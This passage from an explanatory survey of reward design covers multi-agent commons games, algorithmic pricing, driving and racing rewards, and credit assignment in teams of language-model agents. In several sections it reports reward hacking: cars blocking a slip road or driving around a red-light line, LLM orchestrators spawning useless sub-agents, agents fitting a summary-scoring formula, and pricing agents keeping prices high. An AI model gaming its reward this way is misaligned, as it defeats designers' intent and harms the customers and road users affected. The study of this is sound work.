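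After about 1,500 episodes the apples began to recover, and collective return eventually rose slightly above its earlier level. The agents had learned to use a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps, and with fewer agents picking at any moment, the apples had time to grow back. Anyone looking only at collective return could have mistaken this for cooperation, but the agents had not learned restraint. *Gossip Agents* (2026) also attributes sustainability in Harvest to excluding competitors. When Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents, that agent took over a territory, harvested sustainably there and earned more than the others. Equality was lower on maps where agents could more easily keep each other out.

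### Cleanup

In Cleanup, a river gradually fills with waste. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and above a certain level none grow. Each episode starts just above that level. An agent has to leave the orchard to remove waste, and it earns nothing for cleaning. Since everyone can eat the resulting apples, each agent would do best to stay in the orchard while others clean.

Cooperating means giving up something profitable in Harvest and doing something unprofitable in Cleanup. Hughes and colleagues found that ordinary self-interested learners failed at both games. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster version of these games. In its Cleanup, agents rewarded only for the apples they collected themselves had an average return of 0. Apples grow there only if at least three agents cooperate, so an agent that cleans alone gets no benefit.

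### Adding a reward for fairness

Hughes and colleagues borrowed a remedy from economics, where researchers had used it to model people who dislike inequality. Agent i receives

uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over the other agents. The first term, rᵢ, is the agent's own reward. The second subtracts a penalty for each agent that is doing better, and the third subtracts one for each agent that is doing worse. Hughes and colleagues loosely compare these penalties to envy and guilt. The weights α and β set their sizes, and dividing by N − 1 averages them over the other agents.

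The researchers got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With those weights, three agents with rewards of 6, 3 and 0 would receive:

| Own reward | Penalty for being behind | Penalty for being ahead | Reward used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.025 × (3 + 6) = 0.225 | 5.775 |
| 3 | 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 | 0.025 × 3 = 0.075 | −4.575 |
| 0 | 2.5 × (6 + 3) = 22.5 | 0 | −22.5 |

In Harvest and Cleanup, agents pick apples at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single step would mean little. The penalties therefore compare decaying totals of each agent's rewards. At each step, an agent's previous total is multiplied by γλ and its new reward is added, where γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly the total decays.

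This helps explain how a weight as small as 0.05 can change behaviour. An apple stays in the running total for many steps, and an agent that is ahead of everyone loses reward for it at every step. If γλ were 0.96, one apple's contributions to the running total, summed over all steps, would be 1 + 0.96 + 0.96² + … = 25. The penalties would add up to 25 × 0.05 = 1.25, more than the 1 point the apple earned.

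Hughes and colleagues tested each penalty separately in groups of five.

| Penalty | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| For being ahead (guilt) | Large improvement, but a large share of the group needs it | Small improvement when all five agents have it |
| For being behind (envy) | No improvement | Large improvement, even when only one agent in five has it |

In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because this creates apples for the others. In groups where all five agents had the guilt penalty, two of them consistently removed large amounts of waste. The penalty was less useful in Harvest, where the effect of holding back depends on how the apples are arranged, which changes quickly.

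Envy worked in Harvest because it gave agents a reason to punish. Agents could fine each other with a beam that took 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. Suppose the agent with 0 in the earlier example fines the agent with 6. Their rewards become −1 and −44, the third agent's stays at 3, and the fining agent's training reward rises from −22.5 to about −12. A single envious agent could make overpicking unprofitable for the whole group, but the fines used up much of the collective return. Fines didn't help in Cleanup, because fining an agent for staying in the orchard doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

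The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalties. The harm from overpicking normally appears much later, so penalties that aren't delayed give agents an earlier signal of it, much as shaping rewards do.

But inequity aversion is also a hand-designed term, and it can cause new problems. The designer has to choose the weights, how quickly the totals fade and which agents receive the term, and the useful form depends on the game. The envy penalty can also reward destruction. The agent with 3 apples in the first table receives −4.575, but it would receive 0 if nobody had any apples. In a separate test, Hughes and colleagues gave agents a button that removed a richer neighbour's uncollected apples. Agents with the envy penalty learned to press it, even though pressing it earned them no apples. Selfish agents can also exploit agents that have the guilt penalty.

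### Rewarding the group total

A simpler remedy is to give every agent the sum of all agents' rewards. In the earlier Harvest example, picking the last apple would then earn each agent 1, and leaving it would earn each agent 3. This removes the conflict of interest but brings back the credit-assignment problem and the lazy agents from the chapter on Overcooked.

Guo and colleagues measured this trade-off by having agents exchange part of their rewards, similar to team spirit in Dota 2. In the table, a weight of 0.5 means that another agent's apple is worth half as much to an agent as its own, and at a weight of 1 all agents receive the same reward.

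| Weight on another agent's reward | Return in Cleanup | Return in Harvest (open map) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 | 283 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 | 393 |
| 1 | 970 | 420 |

Full sharing was much better than none in both games, but in Cleanup it produced only a little over half the return achieved with a weight of 0.5. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward makes it easier for agents to learn which of their own actions helped. Harvest benefited from more sharing, probably because one selfish agent can do a lot of damage in that game. When the researchers put a single self-interested agent among cooperative ones, it tended to take the last apple in a patch, and the others' returns fell sharply.

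The total also doesn't depend on who gets the apples. Rewards of 6, 3 and 0 add up to the same as 3, 3 and 3. Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, found that seven agents trained on the group total in Cleanup did well, but the same two or three always cleaned while the others ate. Agents trained with a different method, which adjusted how much reward they shared to raise the total and reduce inequality, earned about as much with far more equal returns. They also did better on average with unfamiliar partners, perhaps because they had learned to take turns.

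Sometimes the people who deploy the agents don't want to maximize the group's total reward. Kwon and colleagues give the example of four drivers choosing between two routes. Each route has one stretch that always takes 45 minutes and one that takes 10 minutes per car on it. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 45 + 20 = 65 minutes. A new shortcut then lets drivers skip both 45-minute stretches and use only the other two. All four take it, and each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route alone would take 85 minutes. Training the cars to minimize total travel time would solve this, but each driver wants a shorter trip for themselves and might not buy a car that sometimes chooses a longer one to benefit others.

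### Language models sharing a resource

Researchers now run similar experiments with language models, which usually get their goals from written instructions instead of a reward function. A common test is GovSim, released in 2024. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a version in which agents share a lake of up to 100 fish for 12 rounds. After each round's catch, the remaining fish double, up to 100, but the stock collapses if it falls below 5. If five agents take 10 fish each per round, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, so the group can catch at least 600 fish over the game, compared with 100 if they empty the lake in the first round.

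Only a small fraction of the models in the original study sustained the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that most failures came from poor reasoning about the long-term effects of taking too much. Newer models can often explain the problem but still don't solve it. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in versions of Harvest and Cleanup with hidden rules. Five copies of a model played together without communicating and kept notes from one round to the next. Every team eventually exhausted the orchard in Harvest. Even the strongest model, whose notes explicitly described the dilemma, ended up depleting the orchard or being exploited.

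In Cleanup, learning the hidden rules often improved the agents' results, but fewer and fewer of them did the cleaning. In teams of different models, one cooperative agent could keep the apples growing by giving up some of its own return. In Harvest, a cooperative agent couldn't save the orchard because the others picked the apples it left. These tests were harder than GovSim because the agents had to discover the rules and couldn't negotiate, so the results don't show that newer models are worse at sharing.

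Agents can overuse a shared resource even when their individual goals give each of them a reason to preserve it. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four language-model agents had surplus electricity by day and needed power at night. Each was told to maintain its own supply, but they drew so much from a shared reserve that they had less power later. Each agent's goal was compatible with saving the reserve, so this was closer to a failure of coordination than to a conflict of interest.

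Letting agents make their own rules sometimes helps. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents in a GovSim fishery propose and vote on rules that the simulator then enforced. When fish were plentiful, rule-making raised the share of groups that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the fishery couldn't support all five agents.

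### Pricing: cooperation at the customer's expense

Two competing shops also face a dilemma. Both earn more if they keep prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the other. Here, though, the public benefits when the shops defect.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated competing pricing algorithms with Q-learning in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). In the main experiment, two firms sold similar but not identical products. In each period, each firm's algorithm chose one of 15 prices after seeing both prices from the previous period. Its reward was only its own firm's profit, (price − cost) × quantity sold. The algorithms couldn't communicate and started with no knowledge of the market. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and normally stopped a simulation when neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

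They measured the result with a profit gain,

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per firm, π_N is the profit at competitive prices and π_M is the profit if the firms acted as a monopoly. If competitive profit were 100 and monopoly profit 200, a firm earning 185 would have a gain of 85 percent. Across a wide range of learning settings, the average gain was between 70 and 90 percent. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, it was 85 percent with two firms, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

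Calvano and colleagues tested whether prices were high only because the algorithms hadn't learned to undercut. They forced one algorithm to lower its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the original cut lost money overall. When the researchers made the algorithms very short-sighted or removed their memory of past prices, profits fell close to the competitive level. The algorithms had evidently learned that undercutting would provoke a response.

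These learners managed to cooperate, unlike the ones in Harvest and Cleanup. One likely reason is that a firm can see its rival's last price and respond immediately. Mistakes are also reversible, since prices can recover after a price war, while a bare patch in Harvest can't regrow. Learning was still slow, taking 850,000 periods on average in the middle of the range of settings.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on whose intention the reward is meant to express. If a firm wants more profit, its reward is correct and the algorithm learned well, but the same reward is misspecified for a public that wants low prices because it leaves out the customers. Rewarding the group total would make matters worse if the group included only the firms, because their combined profit is highest at monopoly prices. In Harvest, by contrast, the group total covers everyone the agents affect.

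### Which pricing agents keep prices high

Later work has found that high prices are far from inevitable. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where all customers buy from the cheapest seller. Of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price. But two copies of UCB kept the price 93 percent of the way from cost to the maximum allowed. The researchers also note that high prices between Q-learners depend on the market, the amount of exploration and whether both sellers use the same algorithm.

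The learning rule matters as well as the type of market. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners had a profit gain above 77 percent even when customers saw the two products as identical. A regulator who tested only one algorithm could easily reach the wrong conclusion about the others.

Sellers can also use language models to set prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues, who asked whether such agents would reach high prices without instructions to collude. Bichler and colleagues report that they can, and tested how this depends on how a firm sets up the agent. When the models received the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a price every period, they kept prices high. When each model instead received a summary of its own past results and updated a set of probabilities for different prices every 25 periods, the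 two sellers moved towards competitive prices.

The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't identify which difference matters most. But it does show that you can't predict a model's prices from the model and its instructions alone. Bichler and colleagues also paired differently configured models and found that one sometimes set a high price while the other repeatedly charged slightly less. The prices kept changing, but both could stay above cost.

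Differences between sellers can also bring prices down. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that high prices are harder to maintain when one seller is less patient than the other. The less patient seller gives more weight to the immediate profit from a price cut and less to the price war that follows.

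## Cars on a shared road or track: rewards for speed and for fair driving

In Kwon and colleagues' example, a new shortcut opened and four drivers each chose the quickest route for themselves, which made everyone's trip longer. A single controller for all the cars could avoid that, but only if its reward measured the right thing.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated a motorway where cars from a slip road have to merge into the main traffic. A standard model of human driving controlled most of the cars, and a trained policy set the acceleration of the rest. The designers wanted short journeys, but they rewarded the policy for the average speed of the cars. Policies with small neural networks let their cars merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. The motorway traffic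 then flowed freely and the average speed rose, but the stopped cars sharply increased the average journey time.

Rewarding cars for their average speed can favour blocking a car that wants to merge, as these invented figures show. Suppose four cars drive along a motorway at 20 m/s while a fifth waits on the slip road. The average speed of all five is (4 × 20 + 0) / 5 = 16 m/s. If the fifth car merges and all five slow to 14 m/s, the average falls to 14 m/s, so blocking the slip road gets a higher reward. But blocking can make the average journey longer. Suppose each car has 700 metres to go. If the fifth car merges, all five take 50 seconds. If it is blocked for five minutes and then drives at 20 m/s, it takes 335 seconds while the other four take 35, an average of 95 seconds.

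The two measures differ because a car's speed can't fall below zero, while its journey time keeps growing as long as it waits. Heavier traffic makes the problem worse. With 19 cars on the motorway and one on the slip road, blocking gives an average speed of 19 m/s, so merging gives a higher average only if it slows the motorway cars by less than 1 m/s.

One policy controlled all the trained cars, so this is an example of a misspecified reward with a single learner, not direct evidence of how separate learners would behave. If each car learned separately and received its own speed as its reward, a car on the slip road would get 0 for waiting and 14 for merging. It would have no reason to wait, and cars would be more likely to force their way in. If separate learners all received the average speed, blocking would still earn the most, but they might not discover it.

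Using one policy for many cars is realistic, though. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang et al., 2024) describes a field test in which single-agent algorithms controlled 100 automated vehicles on a highway to smooth traffic.

### Larger networks and lower true reward

Traffic was one of four environments in Pan and colleagues' study. In the others, a policy set Covid restrictions for a simulated city, gave insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine proxy rewards, with three kinds of error among them, to stand in for the "true" rewards that they used only for evaluation.

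| Kind of error | What is wrong with the proxy | Example from traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | It includes the right things in the wrong proportions | The penalty for changing lanes is too small |
| Ontological | It measures a different quantity | Average speed replaces journey time |
| Scope | It measures only part of the area or period that matters | It counts speed only near the merge |

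They then trained policies on each proxy, varying the number of network parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. More capable policies often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, abruptly in four of them. Above a certain size, the networks learned a different kind of behaviour, such as stopping on the slip road, so testing only small networks would have given a designer little warning.

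Other increases in capability had similar effects. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic policy choose its acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In one version of Riverraid, longer training first raised both rewards, then kept raising the proxy while the true reward fell.

How bad these results are depends on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the Covid environment, the proxy left out political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the researchers counted this as a failure because the public might not accept strict rules before visible signs of an outbreak. In the diabetes environment, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. That lowered the true reward only because the researchers had defined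 it as the cost of treatment for a patient with little money.

The other four proxies did not cause such harm as networks grew. One rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also earn points. But a few agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

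Checking each proxy's correlation with the true reward would not have identified most of the bad proxies. Only the proxy that replaced journey time with average speed correlated negatively with the true reward. In most other cases the correlation was strongly positive, even after training had lowered the true reward.

Pan and colleagues also tested detectors meant to identify bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller policy that people had checked. Each detector performed close to chance, or worse, on at least one task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* used the same set of environments to test another approach, correcting the proxy with people's preferences.

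### Fair racing in Gran Turismo

Racing drivers want to get ahead of each other, but the rules forbid knocking opponents off the track. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) trained an agent called GT Sophy to race in Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic PlayStation game. The agent's reward was a weighted sum of several terms, and the researchers tuned the weights by hand for each track.

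| Term | What it adds or subtracts |
|---|---|
| Progress | Adds the distance gained along the track, except while the car is off course |
| Leaving the course | Subtracts more for longer or faster driving off course |
| Hitting a wall | Subtracts more for longer contact or higher speed |
| Tyre slip | Subtracts for sliding, on two of the three tracks |
| Passing | Adds the distance gained on each nearby opponent, or subtracts the distance lost |
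| Any collision | Subtracts a fixed amount for contact with another car, whoever caused it |
| Hitting a car from behind | Subtracts an amount that grows with the square of the difference in velocity |
| Unsporting collision | Subtracts a further fixed amount for certain collisions, on the fastest track only |

None of these terms rewards winning the race. With the progress reward but no passing reward, an agent behind a fast opponent learned to follow it. The follower covered the track just as quickly as the car in front, and trying to overtake would only have risked a crash.

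The passing reward gave the agent a reason to take that risk. It applied to opponents up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind. If GT Sophy starts 10 metres behind a car and finishes 5 metres ahead, it gains 15 metres' worth of reward, and it loses the same amount if the opponent regains its 10-metre lead. The agent therefore couldn't gain extra reward by repeatedly passing a car and dropping back, much as Song and colleagues' footballers couldn't by repeatedly winning and losing the ball. The possible loss also encouraged the agent to defend its position.

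GT Sophy learned to get around a track within hours. Within a day or two it was faster than 95 percent of the human players in the comparison data, and after more than a week it was beating top drivers' lap times. Fairness was harder to put into a formula because human stewards judge it. They accept a small amount of accidental contact. For anything more serious, they interpret ambiguous rules and consider the context, including how the contact affected the cars' races, but the game's signal to the agent showed only that two cars had touched.

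Wurman and colleagues tried several formulas for deciding which driver was to blame for a collision. When they tried to make the formulas more accurate, stewards and test drivers considered the resulting agents much too aggressive. This is probably because any formula that excuses some collisions lets agents cause those collisions without a penalty. For example, if the formula always blamed the car behind, a leading car could brake unexpectedly and cause a crash without being penalized. A steward would notice this trick, but the formula would need a specific rule for it.

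For the final races, the researchers penalized GT Sophy for every collision, with extra penalties for those that stewards would probably consider unacceptable. Penalizing every collision is unfair when another car is at fault, but it leaves the agent fewer exemptions to exploit. On the very fast Sarthe circuit, a larger general penalty was not enough because it made the agent timid, so the researchers also added the penalty for unsporting collisions, which takes some account of blame. It applied when GT Sophy hit a car from behind or from the side on a straight, and when it collided in a bend unless an opponent had run into the back of it.

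The choice of opponents also mattered. A human may brake for a corner slightly earlier than GT Sophy would. An agent that has raced only against copies of itself hasn't encountered this, so it runs into the human's car and gets a penalty. Wurman and colleagues therefore trained GT Sophy against a mixture of earlier agents and the game's slower built-in drivers. Training against only the built-in drivers made it too aggressive, while training against an aggressive opponent made it less competitive.

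GT Sophy first raced against a team of four leading Japanese players on 2 July 2021. Each side had four cars and scored points for their finishing positions in three races, with double points for the last. The humans won 86–70. In the rematch on 21 October, GT Sophy won 104–52. Between the two events, the researchers had:

- improved the training procedure
- enlarged the network
- made small changes to the agent's inputs and rewards
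- improved the set of training opponents

The two scores can't show how much of the improvement came from the reward. In separate tests, the researchers removed parts of the collision penalties from the October version. The agent became noticeably more aggressive, and the test drivers and stewards judged it much too unsporting. Even with all the collision penalties in its reward, GT Sophy was penalized twice for excessive contact in the October race at Sarthe. The humans received one penalty and two warnings.

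People also judged fairness outside the reward function. The researchers saved thousands of policies during training and used automatic tests to narrow them down. A committee then examined the results and videos, and test drivers raced against the final candidates. People could therefore reject an agent for driving unfairly even if they couldn't write down the rule it had broken.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used AI models to do much of the reward design. A language model wrote reward functions from a short description of the task, and a model that could interpret video compared the trained drivers and chose the best. The system produced agents competitive with GT Sophy on one track with one type of car. It therefore seems possible to automate part of the human judgement that went into GT Sophy, though a researcher still checked the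 result of each round and gave written feedback before the next.

### The price of a crash

Balancing progress against collisions matters far more on a public road than in a game. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and proposes eight checks for a reward function. One check compares the return of a car that stays parked with that of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. The researchers could estimate both returns for nine of the reward functions, and seven of those gave the higher return to the car that crashed.

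The reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, is one of the seven. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h gained. It subtracts 2 points if the car is completely in the wrong lane, but only 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre trip, a car that reaches 60 km/h, then swerves out of its lane and crashes halfway, receives 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 points. A parked car receives 0, and a car that arrives safely receives 1,003.

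The other two reward functions rank these outcomes correctly, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk of crashing they allow. One comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing junctions. It subtracts 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and adds 1 point for getting across. If a crossing takes 4 seconds and the time limit is 20, the returns are:

- crash halfway: 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1
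- wait until time runs out: 100 × (−0.01) = −1
- cross safely: 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8

Let p be the probability of crossing safely at which trying to cross and waiting have the same expected return. Then

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p = 9.1 / 10.9 ≈ 0.835. Trying to cross therefore earns more than waiting even if almost one attempt in six ends in a crash. Since each crossing covers about 20 metres, that is one crash for every 110 metres or so of driving. To lower the acceptable risk to one crash in 10,000 attempts, the designers would have had to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 18,000.

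By this measure, none of the nine rewards required a car to drive as safely as a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues roughly estimate such a driver does and still earn more than by staying parked. These figures depend on assumptions about speeds and trip lengths and ignore discounting, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. They also don't predict how often trained cars will crash, because arriving safely earned more than crashing under all nine rewards. The weak penalties matter most when a car can't drive safely and should stay parked.

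Designers have a practical reason to keep the collision penalty low. An untrained car crashes often, so a large penalty can teach it to stay still before it has had a chance to learn to drive. *DriveMind* (2025) describes cars that ended up barely moving when their reward consisted only of a collision penalty. Staying still is the best policy in that case, because the reward gives nothing for making progress. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves.

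At least 13 of the 19 papers also used reward shaping, such as a penalty for changing lanes, which could discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. All eight research groups that explained how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the trained cars behaved acceptably. A reward tuned this way may work only with the algorithm and situations the designers tested.

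Even progress is hard to define. Suppose one taxi always stops halfway to the destination, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both average 50 percent progress, but most passengers would prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose measuring every outcome in money, so that designers don't have to invent weights for unrelated quantities. Some of these figures already exist, such as the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of $11.6 million for preventing one death.

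### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use many of the same reward terms. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) notes that driving rewards usually represent safety with a penalty at the moment of collision, and that only a few studies penalize near misses. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists many terms, including a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car would also receive.

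The reward in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) includes 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If these were the only terms and a parked car received 0, driving would earn more on average than parking as long as fewer than about 71 percent of trips ended in a collision with another vehicle. This figure doesn't describe the whole system, because the full reward also has terms for speed and progress, and safe reinforcement learning usually also limits risk by means other than the reward.

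*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) makes it harder for progress to outweigh a crash. It scores driving in 3.2-second stretches. A car that collides or goes more than half a metre off the road receives −5 for the whole stretch and loses any progress reward from it. But the car keeps its rewards from earlier stretches, so a long drive that ends in a crash could still earn a higher total than staying parked.

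Other recent work trains many cars together and gives each its own reward. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) divides each car's progress reward by its speed, so that fast cars don't earn more just by covering more ground. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained groups of 32 vehicles on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia. They randomized each vehicle's penalties for collisions and other faults, so that careful drivers had to share the road with reckless ones.

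When the researchers tested their policies in CARLA, the cars often ran red lights. In training, a car received a penalty for crossing a line on the road while the light was red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars drove around it in the oncoming lane. This reward hacking accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others occurred because CARLA also counts a violation if the light turns red after a car has crossed the line but before it is fully inside the junction.

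An earlier system, Gigaflow, had very few red-light violations, although Sisask and colleagues believe that it used almost the same rule. Its network was about ten times larger than theirs, and the two systems also differed in their maps and other details of training. Size alone can't explain which systems exploit a loophole, because in Pan and colleagues' motorway experiment the networks that exploited the reward were the larger ones.

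The Tartu reward had no penalty for ignoring stop signs, because the map didn't distinguish them from the much more common yield signs. The cars still learned to give way in many cases, presumably because collisions lowered their reward. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62 percent, the car had nobody to give way to, and in another 24 percent it gave way but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 percent, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation. A penalty for passing a stop sign without stopping would have discouraged all three, but it would also have made cars stop needlessly at Tartu's many yield signs.

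## Teams of language-model agents: graders, tests and shared credit

Some cars in the Tartu simulation avoided the red-light penalty by driving around the line that triggered it. Language models that write programs can exploit their rewards in a similar way, because the reward often depends on passing a set of tests that check only part of what the programmer wants. When several models work as a team, the designer also has to decide which of them to reward for the result.

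Each agent in such a team is a language model that reads a conversation and writes the next message, which may include a call to a tool such as a search engine. A planner and a checker often differ only in their instructions, and both may run on the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). When the team submits an answer, a grader gives the whole team one score, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

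*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, published between January 2024 and July 2026. An agent that uses tools may take 100 turns or more. If only the final score counts, a wrong tool call on turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions that follow it. Only four of the survey's 56 core methods divide credit between agents. One of them, SHARP, estimates what each agent added by comparing different subsets of the team, which is close to a difference reward. Another, MAPPA, uses a separate AI model to score every action.

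Zhang notes that current methods give no separate credit for sending a teammate a useful message. An agent that finds the key fact and passes it on is then in much the same position as the supplier in Overcooked.

### Rewards for format and contribution

Designers often add hand-written rewards to the final score. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, sorts the rewards in use into eight families. One family rewards the orchestrator for properties of the whole system, such as the time saved by working in parallel. The orchestrator is the agent that divides up the work and starts sub-agents. The clearest public example is Moonshot's Agent Swarm, whose orchestrator was trained on a three-term reward and can run 100 or more sub-agents.

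A bonus for parallel work can lead to what Zhang calls pseudo-parallelism, where the orchestrator starts sub-agents that do nothing useful. If each sub-agent added 0.05 to the reward and a correct answer added 1, starting 20 useless sub-agents would give as much reward as solving the task. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) avoids this by leaving speed out of the reward. It trains the main agent and its sub-agents on the team's result, with credit based on what each sub-agent's report contributed.

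Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, argue that complete and accurate measures of teamwork are often unavailable and hard to combine. The rewards they wrote for their own experiments illustrate the difficulty. They used these rewards to imitate human judges, and also trained some teams on them directly. This is the reward for two agents that divide a user's request into calls to software tools:

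| What the reward checks | Weight |
|---|---|
| The team makes at least one readable call | 0.1 |
| The calls use the right functions and arguments | 1.5 |
| The number of calls is right and the agents share them evenly | 0.4 |
| The agents duplicate a call | −0.6 |
| An agent does nothing | −0.3 |
| The team makes too many calls | −0.1 |

Liu and colleagues added the three penalties to prevent reward hacking. On their own, the penalties still favor an unnecessary call over no call, because they deduct 0.1 for an extra call and 0.3 for idleness. The term for the right number of calls has the opposite effect, so a designer would have to check the total reward for each kind of request.

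Their reward for summarizing Reddit posts has a more serious gap, because it doesn't compare the summaries with the post. One agent writes a short summary and the other a longer one. The pair earns points if the summaries have suitable relative lengths, share words and contain linking words, and if the longer one has enough additional vocabulary. Two summaries of something else could therefore score just as well.

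The reward's terms also conflict. For full marks on vocabulary, the longer summary needs more than twice as many distinct words as the shorter one, so the words they share can make up at most half of all the words they use. Training directly on this reward raised the score from 22.9 to at least 93.5 out of 100. The agents had clearly learned the formula, but the score doesn't measure whether the summaries were accurate.

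A reward for contributing doesn't guarantee that both agents contribute. In a programming task used by Liu and colleagues, one agent writes a helper function and the other writes the main program. The team gets a bonus of 1.5 if the main program makes real use of the helper. The best team trained directly on this reward had a test pass rate of 75.2 percent but made valid use of the helper in only 39.7 percent of cases.

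When they instead trained agents on a fixed set of comparisons between solutions, one agent did all the work and the other stayed idle, however many comparisons they added. They think this happened because the untrained models rarely cooperated, so the data contained few examples of cooperation. The agents had failed to learn the teamwork that the bonus favoured.

### Comparing agents with different roles

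Many of these teams learn with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. If R is the score of one attempt, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, then

advantage = (R − μ) / σ.

Training makes the messages in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When half the attempts succeed, a success has an advantage of +1 and a failure −1. If every attempt succeeds, the agents learn nothing from that task, because no attempt is better than average.

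This comparison can mislead when it pools agents with different roles. Suppose agent A's messages score 0.8 or 1.0 and agent B's score 0.0 or 0.2, all equally often. The pooled mean is 0.5. Leaving out the division by σ, the advantages are:

| Message | Compared with the pooled mean | Compared with the agent's own mean |
|---|---|---|
| A scores 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| A scores 0.8 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| B scores 0.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
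| B scores 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

With the pooled mean, training encourages even A's worse messages and discourages even B's better ones. These errors largely cancel over very many samples, because training can't make every possible message from A more likely at once. But each update uses only a few samples, so it mostly reinforces whatever A happened to write.

Teammates who share one final score can still have different averages, because they don't all act equally often in every attempt. Suppose a team with a search agent makes eight attempts at a question and gets seven right. The search agent acts once in one of the successful attempts and three times in the failed one. The group's mean score is 0.875, but the average over the search agent's four actions is 0.25. If its advantages are computed with the group's mean and standard deviation, its action in the successful attempt gets +0.38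 and each of its three actions in the failed attempt gets −2.65.

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, show that pooling can make an agent's updates too large. Apart from a correction that they found to be small, the average squared size of agent k's update is proportional to

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²,

where μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation over agent k's own actions. For the search agent in the example, this comes to about 5.3. Their fix is to calculate each agent's advantage from μₖ and σₖ, which brings the figure down to 1. The search agent's advantages become +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, and they now add up to zero. The reward itself stays the same.

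Feng and colleagues tested the fix on a pair of agents that solve and check mathematics problems, and on a team of three that answers questions by searching. They used two sizes of model for each task, with and without shared weights. Average accuracy over 16 attempts rose from 57.6 to 60.8 percent in mathematics and from 34.7 to 40.0 percent in search, which are relative gains of 5.6 and 15.2 percent.

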